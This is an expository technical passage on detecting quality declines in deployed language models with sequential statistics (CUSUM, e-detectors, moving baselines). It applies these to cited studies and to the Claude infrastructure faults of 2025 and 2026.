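A betting detector does not guarantee a low false-alarm rate either. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, monitored the step-by-step reasoning of a small model on 100 school mathematics problems. Their score lies between 0 and 1 and rises when the model repeats itself or becomes unusually uncertain. The first version assumed that normal scores average at most 0.15, but they averaged 0.23, and it raised an alarm on 93% to 95% of answers. They then raised the assumed limit to 0.41, the 90th percentile of normal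 scores. With this limit, the detector caught about half of the failures but also flagged about 20% of the successful answers, against a nominal rate of 5%.

The guarantee fails whenever recent text, such as a repetitive passage in a sound answer, pushes the expected next score above 0.41.

The reset also means that Ville's inequality doesn't apply. The inequality covers only a gambler who never receives new money, and the CUSUM that Ettifouri and colleagues used in effect replaces lost money at every reset. With a CUSUM, a threshold of 20 guarantees an ARL of only 20 tokens, while their answers averaged about 1,000. Under the e-detector bound on early false alarms, keeping the chance of a false alarm below 5% over their maximum of 2,048 tokens would require a threshold of about 41,000.

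The same paper explains why a token's log-probability is a poor score for this purpose. If the model samples from its own distribution, the log-probability of the chosen token plus the entropy averages exactly zero, whether the text is right or wrong. When a model confidently repeats itself, both terms are close to zero and the monitor raises no alarm. In a test on artificial streams, a monitor based on this sum flagged 63% of the normal streams and only 42% of the confident loops.

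### Conversations that decline from the first turn

A conversation lasts longer than a single answer, but it may never include a normal period for a detector to learn from. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether standard detectors could warn of failing conversations. Three of the monitored scores could be computed without knowing the correct answer: consistency (agreement among repeated answers), coherence (absence of contradictions between reasoning steps), and stability (similarity of wording across repeats).

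The first experiment used 48 mathematics problems, each revealed over four to nine turns. Three models answered them, both with their earlier replies kept in the conversation and with only the user's messages kept. Keeping the replies lowered final success from 90% to 69% for GPT-4o-mini and from 35% to 6% for Mistral-7B. For Llama-4 Scout, success fell from 96% to 85%, a difference within the margin of error.

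Şenol then arranged the completed problems into streams that switched from the second condition to the first, and used shuffled streams to set each detector's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. The best detector found 6.7% of the switches, barely more than expected by chance. After the switch, stability rose for two of the models and coherence rose for one, so detectors designed to flag a decline were testing for the wrong direction of change.

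The second experiment used 100-turn conversations. Each turn updated a budget, an inventory, a laboratory procedure or a project schedule, and asked a question with an exact answer. Şenol matched the difficulty to each of three models in advance. Some conversations, meant as the baseline, kept the same difficulty throughout, while others became harder at scheduled turns.

Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even in the baseline conversations, whose questions never became harder. Most settings for the detectors that monitored accuracy had no threshold that met the 5% false-alarm target. Detectors that monitored the other scores found at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns.

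For GPT-4o-mini, stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over the conversation while accuracy fell from 61% to 8%. A model that has recorded the wrong stock level can repeat the same wrong answer in nearly the same words. A divergence score could also miss this, because a reference model given the same transcript may make the same mistake and produce a similar output. Şenol suggests comparing the answer with one from a fresh query that omits the history or supplies the correct state, which requires an extra model call each time.

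The monitor's design also contributed to the poor results. It averaged the last 20 turns and ignored its first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. The models were old or small by the standards of late 2026. Even the hardest questions were too easy to test a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, so the size of the decline may not apply to current systems.

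### Why the thresholds did not transfer

Şenol replaced the conversation history with an exact summary of the current state to get a stable baseline. Accuracy after turn 20 rose to between 65% and 71%, and the scheduled changes were the only ones left to detect. Detection rules developed on GPT-4o-mini still worked poorly on the other two models. One rule based on coherence flagged 11 of 18 changed conversations for Llama-3 70B and 16 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B, but it also flagged 6 of the 12 unchanged conversations for Llama and 3 of the 12 for Gemma.

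Şenol later tried a CUSUM that took its baseline from the first 30 turns of each conversation and had no delayed start. Applied to accuracy, it detected 13 of 18 changes for GPT-4o-mini, with no false alarms in 12 unchanged conversations. With the same threshold, it detected 14 of 18 changes for Llama-3 70B but raised false alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged conversations.

The study does not isolate the cause, but a threshold set on one model depends on how much that model's scores normally vary and how strongly neighbouring turns are correlated. Both can differ between models, and each model here also had its own difficulty levels. A short baseline adds error even within one model. With 30 independent turns, the estimated mean is typically off by 0.18 standard deviations. A CUSUM adds that error again at every turn, accumulating almost 13 standard deviations over the next 70 turns, less any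 slack the detector subtracts.

Chance may also explain part of the failure. Zero false alarms in 12 conversations is compatible with a true rate as high as 22%. The results for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3 70B could therefore come from the same underlying rate, and the threshold may always have been less safe than those 12 conversations suggested.

A single conversation contains too little evidence for a much better result. If accuracy drops from 80% to 60%, each answer supplies about 0.105 nats of evidence. An e-detector that limits false alarms to 5% over 100 turns needs log 2,000, or 7.6 nats, which takes about 73 turns. A drop to 30% supplies 0.58 nats per answer and takes about 13 turns. This is consistent with Şenol's simulations, where one conversation was enough to reliably detect a drop of about 50 percentage points within 33 turns. The scheduled changes were only 10 to 30 points.

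Pooling conversations helps because it combines their evidence. In the simulations, averaging six conversations at each turn made a drop of 20 points detectable, and averaging 18 did the same for a drop of 10 points. An operator with many simultaneous users could do this, but the alarm would show only that conversations in general were getting worse, not which one had failed.

### Baselines that move

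When normal behaviour changes, the operator has to decide whether the baseline should change with it. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studies this choice in a simulation. Five agents based on GPT-4o-mini exchanged answers to 50 questions and stored what they learned. The correct answers to ten questions changed over time, so an agent had to keep learning to remain accurate. The paper summarises the whole group's behaviour as one number per step and charts it.

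A chart with a fixed baseline from an early period raised repeated alarms as the agents learned. A chart that recalculated its mean and spread from the latest 200 steps mostly stayed within its limits, but raised alarms when one agent suddenly began to give bad answers. When the same fault developed gradually, the limits moved with it and the chart raised few alarms, while the other agents' accuracy slowly declined.

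Helm and colleagues prove that a moving baseline fully adapts to even a sudden change after one full window. By then every score in the window comes from after the change, so the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate. CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same limitation because it can accumulate evidence only while the window contains scores from before the change.

The window length matters a lot in the running example. Suppose CUSUM compares each score with the average of the latest 200, and the mean rises from 0.30 to 0.35. The moving average reaches 0.325 after 100 scores, and from then on the increments are negative on average. The accumulated evidence peaks at about 6.25 nats, just below the threshold of 6.55, so the detector could easily miss the change. With a window of 1,000, the evidence could reach 31 nats, and the alarm would come after about 50 scores, almost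 as soon as with a known baseline.

A longer window does not help with gradual change. Suppose the mean rises by the same amount over 30 days, with 1,000 scores a day. The average of the latest 1,000 scores then trails the mean by only about 0.0008, so the CUSUM hardly responds. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline would usually raise an alarm within the first week, but it would also raise one if the scores rose only because users had moved to a new topic.

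Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every harmful drift. Their proofs cover particular charts and assume that scores are independent under normal conditions, which is not true in their own simulation. The charts also used a summary computed from the complete record, including later steps, so they cannot yet monitor live. Fixing these limitations would not remove the basic difficulty, because a harmless change and a harmful one can produce exactly the same scores.

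*Cautious learning*, by Zago and Capizzi, describes fixed and continually updated estimates as opposite extremes of a trade-off between bias and variance. A fixed baseline needs a large initial sample to be accurate, while an updated one may learn from data that have already changed. As a middle course, Capizzi and Masarotto (2020) delay the updates in *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning*. They report that this makes the ARL more consistent from one installation to another and speeds up detection compared with only widening the limits.

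In the running example, leaving the newest 500 scores out of the baseline would give CUSUM ample time to detect a sudden rise to 0.35 before the baseline moved. The month-long rise would still go undetected, because the baseline would trail it by less than 0.002. An operator can also keep the original baseline and order a review whenever the moving baseline differs from it by more than a set amount, such as 0.02. The reviewer has to read some outputs to decide whether to accept the new baseline. Xie adds that if the change is real, guarantees calibrated on the old behaviour may have to be suspended and rebuilt.

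## The Claude quality faults of August and September 2025

In August and September 2025, three separate infrastructure faults made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. Users noticed before Anthropic's own checks did. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the faults overlapped in time and differed in their symptoms:

| Fault | Start | Models | Share of requests | Fix |
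|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | From September 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | September 2 |
| Errors in choosing tokens | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published | September 4 to 12 |

The first fault sent ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for inputs of up to a million tokens. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change misrouted more requests, and the misrouted share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which also offers Claude, the share never exceeded 0.18%.

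About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of messages misrouted could still have been small. If each message had independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 44 messages would have had a 30% chance of at least one error.

The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. An early notice, quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, dates the problem in Opus 4.1 to the 56.5 hours ending on August 28. Sonnet 4 had the fault until September 2.

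The third fault came from an attempted repair. Anthropic's software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token, because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and ranked different tokens first. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. When they replaced it in August 2025, they exposed a second bug, in a fast approximate search for the most probable tokens. That search returned wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Turning on debugging tools could also change the result.

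### Why the evidence stayed unclear

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August because the complaints persisted and became more frequent. When complaints spiked on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

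Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often gives a correct final answer despite an isolated mistake. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Even a carefully chosen test can give noisy results. In an independent project, NinjaHawk (2026), *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, 2,336 questions were screened, and the model answered about 97% of them either always right or always wrong in four attempts. The project kept 78 questions for daily use, chosen because the model sometimes missed them. With those questions, the change in accuracy between two ten-day windows had a standard error of 1.8 percentage points.

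Suppose accuracy on such a test were 20 points lower for misrouted requests. If 16% of requests were misrouted throughout a window, average accuracy would fall by 3.2 points, which is less than two standard errors. If 0.8% were misrouted, it would fall by 0.16 points, and the test would need about 500 times as many answers for that fall to equal two standard errors. A test sent directly to a correctly configured server would miss the fault no matter how many questions it included.

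### A fault in a small share of traffic

When a fault affects a share ε of requests, the scores follow a mixture of the normal distribution f₀ and the faulty one f₁:

(1 − ε)f₀ + εf₁ = f₀(1 + εg), where g = f₁/f₀ − 1.

The average of g under f₀ is zero, so the terms proportional to ε cancel in the KL divergence. For small ε, this leaves

D ≈ ½ε²E₀[g²].

The evidence in each score is therefore proportional to the square of the share. When the share drops from 16% to 0.8%, a factor of 20, detection needs 400 times as many observations.

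The following hypothetical calculation applies this to the running example and does not reconstruct Anthropic's monitoring. The expected score is 0.30 for an unaffected request and 0.35 for an affected one, a difference of 0.5 standard deviations. Each CUSUM assumes the shift in the overall mean, which is smaller because only some requests are affected. The third column gives the delay as log(ARL)/D, and the last two columns use Siegmund's more accurate approximation.

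| Share affected | Overall mean | Formula, ARL 10,000 | Delay, ARL 10,000 | Delay, ARL 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.35 | 74 | 49 | 86 |
| 16% | 0.308 | 2,900 | 820 | 2,200 |
| 0.8% | 0.3004 | 1,150,000 | 7,800 | 190,000 |

The formula's 1.15 million observations cannot be the real delay at an ARL of 10,000, because the detector would raise a false alarm long before then. The formula applies only when the average time between false alarms is much longer than the time needed to gather evidence. With 0.8% of requests affected, alarms come every 7,800 observations on average, compared with every 10,000 when there is no fault, so an alarm is almost no evidence of a fault. A useful detector needs a much higher ARL, and then the delay is hundreds of thousands of observations.

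At 1,000 scores a day, collecting 190,000 observations takes more than six months. The share of requests affected rose after 24 days, so an operator would have had to score about 8,000 requests a day to get an alarm before then. The peak would not have helped much either, because at 1,000 scores a day only about 42 would have fallen within the worst hour.

Scoring more requests does not remove the need for an accurate baseline. When the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the overall mean rises by 0.0004, which is the typical error in a mean estimated from 62,500 reference scores. A slight change in what users ask could easily shift the mean by more than that.

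Some faults are much easier to detect because the affected answers are unmistakable. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains characters from an unexpected script, up from the usual one in 100,000. An alarm at the first such answer has an ARL of 100,000 and an average delay of 1,000 answers. If the same share of answers instead had scores half a standard deviation higher, a CUSUM with that ARL would take about 90,000 answers to detect the change. A general divergence score is therefore a poor substitute for a specific check when the operator can name the symptom in advance. Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process after the incident.

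### Users who stay on the same server

Claude's routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. As a result, some users got many bad answers while others got none.

Sticky routing can make scores dependent even when there is no fault. If servers normally differ a little, scores from the same conversation tend to be high or low together. For example, if each conversation has 20 scored requests and any two of its scores have a correlation of 0.04, the variance of the conversation's total is 1.76 times what it would be if the scores were independent. For the CUSUM tuned to a 16% fault, this cuts the ARL from 10,000 to about 2,600.

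During a fault, the same clustering can help detection. Twenty high scores from one conversation are stronger evidence of a faulty server than 20 scattered among different users. To use this, a detector can multiply the likelihood ratios within each conversation to get L, then add log(1 − ε + εL) to its CUSUM when the conversation ends, where ε is the assumed fraction of conversations that go to faulty servers. If 0.8% of conversations go entirely to faulty servers, this gives about ten times as much evidence per request as a CUSUM on individual scores. The operator would then do better to score 50 whole conversations a day than 1,000 unrelated requests, provided the threshold allows for the correlation within conversations when there is no fault.

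### Splitting the stream

Separate monitors for different groups of servers avoid much of the dilution. Suppose an operator has 125 groups with equal traffic and one fails completely, so that 0.8% of all requests are affected. In the failed group's own stream, ε is 100%. If each monitor has an ARL of one million of its own scores, the failed group's monitor needs 86 scores to detect the failure. The whole system produces about 11,000 scores in that time, whereas a pooled monitor would need 190,000. The alarm also identifies the failed group.

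Splitting need not increase the false-alarm rate per score. Each of the 125 monitors receives 1/125 of the scores, so together they raise one false alarm per million scores, as the pooled monitor does. But if the operator gives each monitor the pooled monitor's false-alarm rate *per day*, false alarms become 125 times as frequent. False alarms also multiply when the same scores go to several sets of monitors, such as sets split by server, model and region. To keep the overall PFA fixed, a Bonferroni correction for 125 monitors requires another 4.8 nats of evidence, which takes about 39 more scores from the failed group to accumulate.

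Monitoring can be narrowed further to individual users, but each monitor then receives little data. With a million users who each send 20 requests a day, limiting false alarms to one every 1,000 days across all users requires an ARL of 20 billion requests for each monitor. The delay for an affected user is then about 165 requests, or eight days. Each monitor would also need a baseline suited to that user's requests.

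A split by server group works well only if it matches the fault. In the first Claude fault, the relevant stream was ordinary requests on the long-context servers, and counting them would have exposed the routing error without a quality score. The corruption fault occurred only on TPU servers for Anthropic's own API, so a split by hardware and platform would have concentrated the affected responses in one stream.

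In October 2025, after complaints about its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI ran evaluations on each type of hardware and found slightly worse performance on some older machines, which it removed. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the company's main product metrics had given no immediate sign of trouble. The team also linked user feedback to the exact hardware behind each answer. A separate bug, which made answers switch language in mid-sentence, had affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The team found no single large fault that explained the complaints, but it did find that users' setups had become more complicated and that a growing share of sessions used compaction, which replaces a nearly full conversation with a summary. In the team's evaluations, performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose.

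### What providers changed, and what happened in 2026

After the 2025 incident, Anthropic replaced the approximate token search with an exact one. It also promised evaluations that distinguish working systems from broken ones more reliably, continuous quality evaluations on its production systems, and better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

The emphasis on evaluations drew criticism. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who pointed to an apparent absence of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. A unit test can compare the token search's output directly with the correct answer, so it can detect a bug that affects only a small share of traffic. It could have caught this bug only if it included the batch sizes and configurations that triggered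 it.

The next major decline came in March and April 2026, and again users' complaints led to the discovery. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the software around the model:

- On March 4, Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium. Internal tests had found slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and Anthropic accepted the trade-off. It reversed the change on April 7 after users objected.
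- On March 26, an update intended to discard old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, began to discard it at every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on April 10.
- On April 16, a new instruction limited the length of Claude's messages. The evaluations before release had found no decline. A broader set during the investigation included one that fell by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

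Neither internal use nor evaluations initially reproduced the problems. The promised production checks may not have covered these changes, because the API was unaffected. The second change shows the value of splitting the stream once more, since only sessions that had been idle for an hour had the bug. The bug also caused repeated cache misses, which Anthropic believes made users reach their usage limits sooner. Tracking cache misses in resumed sessions could have revealed the bug without judging the answers' quality.

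Accounts of two other 2026 incidents do not show whether a continuous quality check detected them. *Incident History*, a copy of Claude's status notices, records a fault in April that lasted nearly ten hours and reduced the quality of some structured outputs (answers in a required format) but affected no other requests. A user's post, *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, reports that OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had unintentionally moved about 3% of turns in two ChatGPT modes to a smaller model.

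Automatic alerts are more established for speed and availability, which a provider can measure on every request without judging the answer. OpenAI's *How OpenAI's Performance Factory keeps ChatGPT fast* describes agents that investigate such alerts. They handled more than 1,700 investigations in just over three months and found the root cause in over 600 of them. For answer quality, one proposed signal is disagreement between models from two providers. *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, a commentary from late October 2026, found no published case of anyone using this signal as a live production alarm with a measured false-positive rate.
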